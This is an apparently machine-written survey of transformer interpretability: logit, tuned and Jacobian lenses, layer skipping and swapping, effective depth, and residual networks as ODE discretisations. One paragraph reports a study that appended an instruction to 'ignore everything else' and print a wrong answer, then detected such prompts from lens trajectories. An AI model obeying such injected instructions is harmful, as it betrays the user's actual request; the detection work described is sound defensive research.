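The logit lens works much worse on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found no interpretable predictions in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, even with a variant of the lens that keeps the model's last layer. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers, the opposite of what nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2.

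Even where the logit lens gives sensible readings, they can be biased: averaged over many texts, it gives some tokens far more or far less probability than the final layer does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B this bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ from those of the much larger Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues argue that such readings cannot be a belief responding to evidence, because a forecaster whose estimate for an outcome rises on average should have started higher.

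They identified two causes. The updates that the logit lens leaves out do not average zero, so dropping them shifts the state away from what the final step normally receives. The format also drifts. The directions along which the states vary most change with depth, and a few dimensions with extreme values appear at some layers and not at others. The tuned lens has one correction for each:

TunedLensₗ(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

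Each layer has its own affine map, which multiplies the state by a matrix Aₗ and then adds a constant vector bₗ. The matrix converts the state into the coordinates of the final layer, and the vector represents the average of the missing updates.

Belrose and colleagues trained these maps by freezing the model and adjusting Aₗ and bₗ to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the reading. This is a distillation loss, which trains one predictor to imitate another. Because the target is the model's output rather than the correct next token, training doesn't push the lens to learn facts about language that the model lacks. Training a full set of maps takes less than an hour on eight GPUs.

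The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and consistently lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a predictor is about the actual next token. For example, a perplexity of 20 corresponds to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens's perplexity tended to fall from layer to layer and approach the model's own smoothly.

Like results from any probe trained separately at each layer, this is weak evidence of refinement. A network that detected edges first, then curves and then faces would show the same pattern, since faces are more useful than edges for naming the object. Belrose and colleagues also applied the map trained on one layer to the states of another. In Pythia 12B, this raised the error only modestly for neighbouring layers. The error rose more between layers whose states vary along different directions (the increase had a rank correlation of −0.78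 with the similarity of the layers' covariances). Nearby layers therefore share approximately the same format, but the format changes over the depth of the network.

Fine-tuning changes the format surprisingly little. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, they did at most 0.3 bits per byte worse than maps trained on Vicuna itself, and on a set of assistant conversations the difference was not significant.

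### Does a trained lens reveal a prediction or supply it?

Suppose a model has two tokens, A = (1,0) and B = (0,1), and, ignoring normalisation, scores a state by its dot product with each. At some middle layer the state is (0,1), and the later layers rotate it to (1,0), so the model outputs A. The logit lens applied at the middle layer gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1, so it predicts B. A tuned lens learns the rotation, so it maps (0,1) to (1,0) and predicts A.

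There are two ways to interpret this. The middle state may already have encoded "A comes next", but in different coordinates from the final layer, in which case the tuned lens reveals a prediction that the logit lens misses. Or the state may have encoded "the current token is B", and the later layers look up what usually follows B. In that case the model had not yet made a prediction, and the tuned lens performed that lookup. The states, the fitted map and the reading are identical in both cases, so even a perfect training score cannot show which interpretation is right.

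A tuned lens can add accuracy that doesn't come from the model's layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the logit lens and the tuned lens to the embeddings of a 12-layer language model, before any layer had run. Top-1 accuracy was 0.7% with the logit lens and 3.5% with the tuned lens, a difference that can only come from the tuned lens's fitted map. After the first layer the figures were 3.0% and 9.0%, and the two lenses agreed at the last layer. The fitted map adds little at the embedding, but nobody knows how much it adds in the middle of a network.

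The distillation loss discourages the lens from learning anything the model never computes, but not from computing early what the model computes in later layers. The lens can do only some of this, because it reads one position at a time and so cannot bring in information from other tokens, and because an affine map cannot reproduce a strongly nonlinear step.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens depends on the same features as the model. They searched for the direction in the state whose removal most changed the lens's prediction, then the next most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they set the state's component along it to its average value. They then removed the same directions inside the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered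 to the lens also mattered to the model.

In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from another text. The lens's reading and the model's output tended to change in similar ways. The changes were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These experiments rule out a lens that relies on features the model ignores. They can't distinguish between the two interpretations of the rotating state, because erasing its second coordinate would change both the reading and the output under either interpretation. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) therefore treats a tuned-lens reading as a measure of the information available in a state, not of how the model's own output step uses it.

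The choice of lens can change or reverse a conclusion. For each question, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer at which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing and the training step at which the model's answer had become fixed. If harder questions need more layers and more training, the two should be positively correlated. On a task of judging whether two questions are duplicates, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight of eleven tasks.

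The untrained logit lens is better for other purposes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used lenses to choose the layer at which to add a vector that steers the model's output. On Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens picked the best layer or one nearly as good for four of five task families, while the tuned lens did so for only one. On analogies, the tuned lens chose layer 21 instead of layer 24, and steering at layer 21 had only 8% of the best effect. The paper's explanation is that the steering vector reaches the output through the model's own final step, which the logit lens uses unchanged.

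### Do early layers guess common words?

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to propose a more specific account of refinement, "guess-then-refine". They gave GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B passages from Wikipedia, cut off at random points. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the output. Later layers changed almost 80% of these early predictions. They concluded that a model guesses a frequent word when it has little information about the context, then replaces it as the context becomes available.

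The logit lens gives nearly the opposite result on the same models, with rare tokens from outside the thousand most common dominating the early layers. The researchers attribute this to the logit lens's known failures at early layers, and they ran several checks on the tuned lens.

First, they averaged the probability that the tuned lens gives each token over many passages. These averages matched those at the model's output, so the lens does not give common words too much probability overall. But a lens applied to a state with no information would also pass this check. To minimise its loss, it would predict the average of the model's final predictions for every passage, so its averages would match exactly. Its top token would always be the same very common one. If "the" had an average probability of 5% and every other token had less, "the" would be the top token for every passage.

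A bias from training could explain why common words dominate only in the early layers, because a lens that predicts common words when the state contains little information will do so less as the states become more informative. So their other argument against such a bias, that it should affect every layer since all the maps have the same loss, does not follow either.

For their third check, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top reading in the early layers. This is the best of the three checks, because it shows that the result does not depend on how often training corrected the lens on that word. But the other common tokens kept their full weight, and a map that moves uninformative states towards them may raise "the" as well. GPT-2's final step also favours common words. *J-Lens a failed replication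 on GPT-2*, a blog post, found a correlation of 0.656 between a constant that this step adds to each token's score and the log of the token's frequency. The logit lens includes the same constant, so the constant cannot be the whole explanation.

The frequent words could therefore come from the lens. The experiment does show that an affine map can extract little information about the next token from early states. To show that the model itself makes these predictions, one would have to change an early state so that the lens no longer decodes it as "the", and find that this change affects later layers.

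The same problem affects another of Gupta and colleagues' results. Determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. A lens that defaults to common words would produce part of that gap by itself, because it would be right early whenever the model's final prediction was a common word.

Gupta and colleagues' evidence from multiple-choice questions is stronger because it includes a causal intervention. On a test with the options A to D, the four letters first rose near the top of the lens readings, and the choice among them appeared in the second half of the network. Gupta and colleagues then took a state from a different task, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", and copied it into the model during the multiple-choice task. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive"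 or "negative" when they copied it at a later one. Evidently, the state at that position comes to determine the set of possible answers partway through the network. The lens predicted the layer of this change well in three of the four models, but not in Llama3-8B.

### When later layers make a prediction worse

Predictions read from successive layers can approach the model's final answer without approaching the correct one. Belrose and colleagues gave models prompts containing worked examples with wrong answers. In three models, accuracy peaked at around 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the output, apparently because the later layers followed the incorrect examples.

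*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) found a similar decline without misleading examples. The study gave models sequences from a random process whose true next-token probabilities are known. Tuned-lens readings from early-to-middle layers were closer to these probabilities than the final output was. The lens was trained only on the model's output, so it could not have learned the true probabilities from its training. The study suggests that the later layers apply patterns learned from ordinary text that do not suit the artificial process.

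The path of the readings can also reveal unusual inputs. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice prompts, some of which they altered by appending an instruction to ignore everything else and print a given wrong answer. At each layer they recorded the log probability of every possible answer. They then tested whether an outlier detector fitted only to the paths of normal prompts could identify the altered ones. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random altered prompt as more unusual than a random normal one. The better of two detectors scored 1.00 on five of nine tasks and between 0.64 and 0.81 on the others. Paths from the logit lens gave lower scores on most tasks.

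Detecting the attacks may not have required the path of predictions across layers. A detector that used a single state from the middle layer matched the tuned-lens detector on six tasks, did better on two and did worse on one. The experiment also used only one fixed attack message, so it does not show how well either method would detect other forms of attack.

### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final answer directly, so it can hide the steps in between. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, raises this objection and cites evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. The evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026), which introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

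The J-lens asks how a small change in a state would affect what the model says, now or later in the text. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give its formula:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t

JLens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U Norm(Jₗhₗ))

Here t is the position of the state that changes, and t′ is the position, either t or later, where the effect appears in the final state. At each layer, every pair of positions in every text has its own Jacobian, and the lens averages these into one matrix. Because the average includes later positions, a reading can contain words that the state prepares the model to output later, even if they are unlikely to come next.

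In the example with tokens A and B, the Jacobian of the later layers is the rotation, so the J-lens also reads A, and the earlier dispute applies to it too. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) describes a reading as replacing all later layers with one linear map. The J-lens therefore supplies later computation by design, but it derives its map from the effects of changes rather than from a fit to the output.

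Yan and colleagues worked out when the two approaches agree. Let y be the average of the final states at this and later positions. If the states h follow a Gaussian distribution and y is a smooth function of h, then the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction of y from h:

J = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

To see why the distribution matters, suppose h is a single number and the later layers cube it, so the derivative is 3h². If h has a standard Gaussian distribution, the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If h is always close to 1 or −1, the average derivative is still about 3, but the slope of the best-fitting line is about 1. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from the distribution and from curvature both shrank towards the output. Yan and colleagues use this to explain why the J-lens often fails in early layers.

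The theorem treats y as a function of one state, although states at other positions also affect it. Suppose a final state is the sum of two earlier states, at different positions, that are always equal. Changing one of them by 1 changes the sum by 1, so the Jacobian is 1. But the sum is always twice either state, so the best linear prediction from one state has a slope of 2. A fitted lens therefore includes contributions from correlated states at other positions, which the J-lens leaves out.

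Yan and colleagues also measured how much each pair of positions contributes to the average. A small share of pairs had most of the effect. Some linked a state to its own position or a nearby one, where it affects the next token. Others involved positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the expected intermediate concepts appeared in the top ten words at an average of 22.1 places per prompt, up from 18.7. This lens did no better on multi-step questions, and the measure does not control for wrong concepts. Yan and colleagues describe the work as in progress.

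### What the Jacobian lens finds and misses

The J-lens is most useful for intermediate results that the model does not output. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared it with the logit lens on Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer chat model. One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Across 25 such questions that the model answered correctly, the J-lens ranked the state among its top five words at the city's position from a median of layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens. A wrong state never appeared in the top five of either lens. For final answers, the J-lens's advantage was only one or two layers.

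They then tested whether the model uses what the lens shows. At the city's position in layer 21, they replaced the hidden state's component along the J-lens direction for "Texas" with one for "California". Such edits made the model produce the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. Edits using logit lens directions did so in 38%, and random edits never did.

The J-lens failed to detect other words. When the model had to give the opposite of a word or its French translation, edits along J-lens directions succeeded at most 1% of the time. Copying the whole state from a prompt with a different word succeeded in 80% to 88% of cases, so the state did contain the information. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the lens fails here because it averages over contexts. A name has much the same effect in every context, while the effects of a word with many meanings, such as "flat", partly cancel out.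 Consistent with this, words with more dictionary senses ranked lower in the readings. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, a limit that *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to remove.

Attempts to replicate the original findings have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and finds the J-lens better than the logit lens. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The two models differ greatly in size and age, and nobody has shown which difference explains the conflicting results.

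The Dallas question also shows how a sequence of readings can mislead. The model worked out the capital from the copy of "Texas" at the city's position, and the copy at the last position of the prompt played little part, although it was just as readable. At the last position, the J-lens showed the state before the capital in 92% of the American questions, at median layers of 23 and 27 respectively, as if the model were deriving one from the other there. But when Zahedi and colleagues swapped the state at that position, the model gave the new state's capital in at most 8% of cases. When they replaced "Texas" with "California" in the Dallas question, it answered "California" instead of "Sacramento".

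## Do all layers of a language model refine, or do they have different jobs?

A lens shows how the decoded prediction changes from layer to layer, but not what each layer did to change it. Neighbouring layers do overlapping work under the iterative inference hypothesis, while particular components do particular jobs under the circuit hypothesis. The standard example of a circuit is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the one before it, so the two heads only work in that order.

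Removing a layer can help distinguish the two hypotheses. The model should still work if its layers overlap in what they do, but if each layer has its own job, everything that depends on the removed layer's job should break.

### Skipping and swapping layers

Belrose and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to repeat Veit and colleagues' block-deletion experiment on transformers. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer barely raised the perplexity.

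In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined this more closely in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. They skipped one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining. The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy. That range must exclude the first layer, because skipping or swapping it ruined every model's predictions. Swapping the last two layers was just as harmful in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

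In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than skipping one. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the operations give the same result in either order. But layers with different jobs can also be swapped without changing the result, if neither depends on the other's output. Suppose one layer adds (1,0) to the state and the next adds (0,1), whatever their inputs. Together they add (1,1) in either order, while skipping one leaves only (1,0) or (0,1).

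The averages also hide computation that is essential but rarely needed. Most tokens in ordinary text may not need a given circuit, so removing a layer can leave most predictions unchanged even if a few depend on it. Csordás and colleagues point out that studies of skipping and reordering layers repeatedly find models much less robust on mathematics than on other tasks. Mathematics is also where one would most expect later steps to need the results of earlier ones.

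### Four proposed stages

From these experiments and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that a language model works in four stages:

1. **Detokenisation.** Early layers assemble word pieces and nearby words into units. A head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, for example, carries information from the earlier pieces of a long word to its last piece. Attention to the nearest tokens is strongest in these layers.
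2. **Feature engineering.** Middle layers work out what the words mean in context. A linear probe that judges whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences does best here, but logit lens readings are still spread over many tokens.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the midpoint, the MLPs contain neurons whose output weights raise the scores of particular tokens. They are most common at about 85% of the depth, and the lens readings approach the final prediction fastest where their number is rising.
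4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last few layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens become more common than those that raise them.

The evidence for these stages varies in strength. Lad and colleagues tested the idea of an ensemble by training probes to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons that raise the scores of "-ing" tokens beat probes on single neurons, and sometimes beat the model itself. This shows that the information is spread over many neurons, but not that the model combines them as the probes did.

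Some causal evidence supports the idea that later layers sharpen predictions. Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice, and tried this with blocks at different depths. Repeating layers in the second half of the network made the predictions more confident, and repeating those at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores.

The proposal combines the two hypotheses, with different jobs for layers in different stages and overlapping jobs for layers within a stage. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

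### Why the residual stream grows

Another way to find out what layers do is to compare the size of each layer's update with the size of the state it changes. In a pre-norm model, the state usually grows with depth, and as it grows, an update of the same size becomes smaller relative to it.

Each sublayer reads a normalised copy of the stream, so the length of the stream does not affect the length of the sublayer's update. Csordás and colleagues explain that all sublayers therefore produce updates of the same expected length before training. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the squared length of their sum is about the sum of their squared lengths. A hundred such updates of length 1 sum to a vector of length about 10.

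The residual stream can grow faster than that in trained models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, its length increases by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which makes it almost five times as long. To cause this growth, an update must be 4.5% as long as the state if it points in the same direction, or 30% as long if it is perpendicular.

Growth in the state's length alone makes later updates relatively smaller. Suppose an early layer and a late layer each add an update of length 1, perpendicular to the current state. If the early state has length 2, the update is half as long as the state and turns it by 27 degrees. If the late state has length 20, the update is 5% as long and turns it by only 3 degrees. The next layer normalises the state before using it, so the early update changes that layer's input substantially, while the late update barely changes it.

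Yet both updates have the same length in the final sum, and the last normalisation divides both by the same number. The relative size of an update therefore measures how much a layer changes the next layer's input, but is a poor guide to how much that layer contributes directly to the output.

A model can offset the growth of the stream by learning larger weights in its later layers, as in GPT-2 XL, where the attention and MLP updates grow along with the stream. Csordás and colleagues note that weight decay discourages these larger weights in most models. Growth may also be useful. To erase old content exactly, a layer would have to subtract a vector of the right length, which is hard because it receives only the normalised stream. If layers write longer and longer vectors instead, the old content becomes a smaller share of the stream.

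### What the second half of the layers does

Csordás and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. They repeated the main experiments on smaller and larger Llama models and on three Qwen 3 models.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of updates relative to the residual stream stays fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rises again in the last few layers. If updates stayed the same length while the stream grew steadily, their relative size would decline gradually, so the sharp drop suggests a change in what the layers do.

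The cosine between the update and the state starts near zero, is mostly positive for a few layers, and is then mostly negative until the same point in the middle of the network, where it abruptly turns positive again. Csordás and colleagues interpret this to mean that the first half of the network gathers context and then erases much of the state, while the second half strengthens what is already there.

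They add a caveat about superposition, the hypothesis that models store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose the state holds one feature, along (1,0), and a layer writes a new one along a direction 60 degrees away. The cosine between them is 0.5, which looks like strengthening even though the feature is new. The cosine does change sign near the middle layers, but "erasing" and "strengthening" are interpretations of that change.

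The layer-skipping experiments by Csordás and colleagues avoid this difficulty. After skipping a layer, they measured the relative change in each later layer's update and kept the largest value over all positions and prompts, in case a layer matters only occasionally. In the second half of the network, even these largest changes were small. But skipping a late layer altered the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. They conclude that the late layers do important work, mostly independently of each other.

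Some of that independence may come from the growth of the residual stream. If an update's norm is only 5% of the state's, removing the update hardly changes the next layer's input, whatever the update contains.

They then skipped a layer only at tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. This is partly because a state can influence later positions only through attention in higher layers, and the last layer has none above it. But the layers just past the middle have half the network above them, so their small effect suggests that later tokens make little use of what these layers write.

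Logit lens results are consistent with this, since the readings begin to approach the model's final prediction at about the layer where the effect on future tokens disappears. Csordás and colleagues infer that the second half mainly adjusts the probabilities for the current token and does not compute results for later use.

Not every model divides at the middle. In Qwen 3 32B, early layers make little use of what other early layers computed at previous tokens. Information from earlier text starts to flow in at around layer 40, much of it through a single layer. The model's late layers contribute more than its early ones.

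Csordás and colleagues also found signs of circuits. They removed a layer's update from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change affect any other layer. In a few pairs, some far apart, the later layer depended strongly on the earlier one, as it would in an induction head. So some layers work in sequence even in a model whose late layers are largely independent.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

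Within one pass, a layer can use only the results of earlier layers. If a model solves a problem step by step, its later steps should therefore run in later layers, and problems with more steps should need more layers.

Csordás and colleagues tested this by replacing a token's state with an uninformative average at different layers. Once the replacement no longer changes the answer, the model has finished using that token. In an arithmetic problem, every token affected the answer until about the middle of the network, whichever step it belonged to. They saw no sign that the model completed earlier steps before starting later ones. The results were less clear for a two-hop question, which requires one fact to find the next.

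They also calculated a depth score for each problem:

d = (1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + … + L·e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L)

Here eₗ is the importance of layer l, measured by its effect on later tokens. A higher score means the later layers matter more. The score did not rise with difficulty in a set of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of hops in a set of factual questions.

This score can miss the change it was meant to detect. In a four-layer model, importances of 0, 1, 1, 0 give a score of 2.5, and so do importances of 1, 1, 1, 1, though the second pattern uses twice as many layers. If a hard problem made earlier layers important too, the score would even fall.

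To study what extra layers add, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model. The researchers concluded that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps. However, the best match can still be poor, and any new computation would be in the part that the maps fail to predict. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only one pair of models.

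The extra layers still seem to help. In the same paper's comparison of 132 base models, deeper models scored better on benchmarks even after controlling for width.

### Effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned this approach into numbers that can be compared across models. They define effective depth in three ways:

- the layer where the cosine between update and state turns from negative to positive
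- the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the model's by more than 0.3

They measured these in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including base models, versions tuned to follow instructions, and versions that learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write out long chains of reasoning. The tasks were HellaSwag (everyday language understanding), GSM8K, and AIME24 (a mathematics contest for strong high-school students). The results for two of the 64-layer models are typical:

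| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, base | cosine | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| | lens divergence | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| | lens overlap | 61 | 59 | 60 |
| R1-trained version | cosine | 42 | 42 | 46 |
| | lens divergence | 58 | 55 | 57 |
| | lens overlap | 61 | 58 | 58 |

Neither harder tasks nor training on long reasoning consistently moved the change to deeper layers. In larger models, it came at a higher layer number but at a similar fraction of the model's depth. By the cosine measure, it came between 56% and 75% of the way through the model in all but one case. Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models improve by writing more tokens rather than by computing more deeply for each one.

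The cosine and lens measures differ by more than ten layers in these models, so they don't locate a common boundary. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their lens measures are unstable. For the smallest R1-trained model, the divergence measure put the boundary at layers 20 and 24 on two of the tasks and at layer 1 on GSM8K.

The name "effective depth" is also misleading, because layers beyond that depth still affect the output. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping such layers changes the output as much as skipping early ones, though Hu and colleagues describe them as "ineffective" for building features.

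### Evidence that models combine results across layers

Both studies average over all the tokens in an answer, and many of those tokens may be easy even when the problem is hard. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using questions with one-word answers. Each question is a short story about family relations. For example, if Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister called Elizabeth, the model should complete the last sentence to say that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The stories have two to ten links, and the pretrained models have up to 14 billion parameters.

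In most of the smaller models, logit lens readings began to improve at the same layer for short and long chains. In several of the largest models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they improved several layers earlier for short chains, as one would expect if longer chains need more steps.

Curth and colleagues also traced where the information went. They changed one relation in a story so that the model's answer changed, then copied a single state from the original run into the altered one. They measured the share of the original preference that returned. Suppose the original answer leads the new one by 2 logits in the original run and trails it by 2 in the altered run. If it leads by 1 after the copy, the copy has restored 3 of the 4 lost logits, or 75%.

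Copying the state of the changed word restores the answer only while the rest of the model still depends on that state. In longer stories, the information moved away from that word at earlier layers. So the models seem to use more layers for longer chains partly by starting sooner, which the depth score would not count as greater depth.

In the main version of this experiment, all the relations in the original stories were brothers and sisters, and the researchers swapped one for a parent, an uncle or an aunt. A model could therefore output "uncle" by picking out the one unusual word, without working through the chain. A repeat with more varied stories showed consistent trends. But the researchers included any story in which the prediction changed, even if both answers were wrong, so the experiment tracks information, not successful reasoning.

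Curth and colleagues call the evidence from pretrained models limited. They found clearer evidence in GPT-2 and Pythia models that they finetuned on the task, especially when the training did not preserve general language ability. Csordás and colleagues found little such change when they finetuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on arithmetic, but small transformers that they trained on mathematics from scratch used more depth for later steps. The fixed depth of ordinary language models may therefore come more from their training than from their architecture.

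The most direct evidence of composition across layers comes from editing an intermediate result. For example, when Zahedi and colleagues replaced "Texas" with "California", later layers must have used the edited result to look up California's capital.

Other work also suggests that layers have different jobs. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes a pathway in which early layers identify the intermediate entity and later layers use it to finish the inference. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment that corrected wrong multi-hop answers by patching specific attention modules in the middle layers. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), researchers have located the two hops of a question at different layers and token positions.

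The entities needed to answer a question don't always become readable in the order a written argument would use them. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) decoded the entities in multi-hop questions. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last token in an earlier layer than the first intermediate entity did at the position of the question's subject. If the model solved the hops strictly in order, the intermediate entity should become readable first. The model may have recalled the answer by a shortcut, or used the intermediate entity before the decoder could read it.

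Long chains seem to be even harder. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied CODI, a model that reasons in a series of internal states instead of written words. CODI formed both intermediate results on a three-hop arithmetic task, but with four or more hops, only the last intermediate result appeared.

### Whether the two pictures conflict

The strong versions of these two views conflict, since a layer with a unique job is not interchangeable with its neighbours, but weaker versions can both be true of one model. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) distinguishes three ways to use depth: composing results, refining the state along a smooth path, and ensemble averaging, in which many layers make similar estimates and their errors partly cancel. If each estimate has an independent error with variance 1, the average of n estimates has variance 1/n. Doubling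 the number of layers would then halve the error variance without adding any steps of reasoning.

The choice of experiment also affects whether layers seem to refine a prediction or do different jobs. Averages over many tokens favour refinement because they mostly reflect what most layers do most of the time. Researchers who intervene on two-hop questions are more likely to find circuits, since they choose questions that require an intermediate result. Both findings can be true of the same model if it uses a few layers to look up the capital of Texas and many others to adjust the probability of "Austin".

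Researchers still disagree about how many steps a model can chain together in one pass. Intervention experiments support two-hop composition, but the evidence for longer chains is much weaker. Csordás and colleagues find that models use the same amount of computation for every problem, while Curth and colleagues find that some of the larger models use modestly more on harder problems.

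## Do the layers repeat one operation, as a differential equation or a loop would?

If one layer retrieves the name of a capital city and another adjusts the probability of that answer, the two layers compute different functions. Still, researchers have made the idea of a repeated operation precise in two ways. Some treat a residual network as an approximation to a differential equation, whose state changes continuously with depth. Others build looped models, which apply the same layers several times in one forward pass. Because looped models repeat an operation by design, researchers can use them to test whether repetition leads to refinement.

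### Residual blocks as Euler steps

An ordinary differential equation (ODE) specifies the velocity of a state at every moment. Solving it means finding the path that has this velocity throughout. Euler's method, the simplest numerical approach, divides the time from 0 to 1 into N steps and moves the state in a straight line during each one:

h becomes h + (1/N)·F(h)

An Euler step of size 1/N for the differential equation dh/dt = F(h) replaces h with h + F(h)/N, which is a residual block with its update multiplied by 1/N. For example, if F(h) = h and the state starts at 1, the exact solution at time 1 is about 2.718. One Euler step gives 2, two give 2.25, ten give 2.59 and a hundred give 2.70.

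Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, examine when this resemblance is more than formal. In a neural ODE, a neural network φ(h, s) gives the velocity of state h at time s, which takes the place of depth, and the output is the solution at time 1. A neural ODE needs less memory in training because it can recover earlier states by solving the equation backwards. An ordinary network must store the state after every block, which takes about 22 GiB for a 152-layer ResNet with 128 images per batch, compared with 220 MiB for its parameters.

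An ODE repeats one operation only if its velocity φ depends on the state alone, which corresponds to blocks with identical weights. In general, φ can also change with time. Like a stack of rotating blocks, an ODE can also turn the state in circles forever without refining anything.

### When the match fails

To compare a network with an ODE, Sander and colleagues choose a velocity φ that equals each block's function Fₙ at that block's depth and varies smoothly in between. They then bound the distance between the network's state and the ODE's state at the same depth:

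distance ≤ C·(e^L − 1) / (2LN)

L limits how fast the velocity changes with the state, and C is the largest acceleration in the region that contains the path. Despite the N in the denominator, a deep network can still be far from its ODE, because C can grow with N too. If neighbouring blocks compute very different functions, the velocity changes by a large amount within a time of 1/N, so the acceleration grows in proportion to N and cancels the benefit of more layers.

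Their counterexample is simple enough to work by hand. Each block has one weight, which alternates between +1 and −1, and its function F is the weight squared. Every block therefore adds 1/N, and a network that starts at 0 outputs 1. The ODE instead moves the weight in a straight line from +1 to −1 between blocks. When the weight passes through 0, so does the velocity. At a fraction u of the way through a step the weight is 1 − 2u, so the average velocity is:

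∫₀¹ (1 − 2u)² du = 1/3

The ODE outputs 1/3 however many blocks the network has. Bounded weights are therefore not enough to guarantee a match.

The example also shows that a finished network does not determine which ODE it approximates. Every F equals 1 here, so an ODE that interpolates these functions instead of the weights outputs 1, as the network does. Sander and colleagues give a different counterexample for that kind of interpolation, in which block n has F = n. The network adds (N − 1)/2 to its input and the ODE adds N/2, so they differ by 1/2 for every N, but this requires functions that grow with depth.

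A ResNet can also do things that a neural ODE cannot. Two solutions of a neural ODE that start at different points never meet, so in one dimension they keep their order. When Sander and colleagues trained a 300-layer ResNet to compute −x²/2, the paths of different inputs crossed. In a network trained to compute x²/2, the paths were smooth and did not cross.

They also proved a positive result for linear blocks, where Fₙ(h) = θₙh and θₙ is a matrix. It assumes that the weights and the loss start small, and that the initial weights of neighbouring blocks differ by at most a constant divided by N. An idealised form of gradient descent then keeps neighbouring weights this close throughout training, because neighbouring blocks receive nearly the same gradient. As N grows, the weights approach a smooth function of depth, with an error proportional to 1/N. But networks usually start from independent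 random weights, which are not close together, and useful networks are not linear.

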